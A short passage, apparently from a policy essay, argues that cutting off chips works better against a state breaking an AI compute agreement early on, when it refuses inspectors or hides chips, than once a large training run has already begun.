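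The critics are right that a narrow cut-off will probably come too late to stop a large training run that has already started, unless the violator depends on rented chips or the other states can disable the chips it owns. The case for a cut-off is much stronger earlier, when a state refuses inspectors, fails to declare some of its chips or builds more factories than the agreement allows. That state may still be months or years from a dangerous model, so a cut-off has time to work. The state also has less to gain by holding out than one whose model is almost finished.
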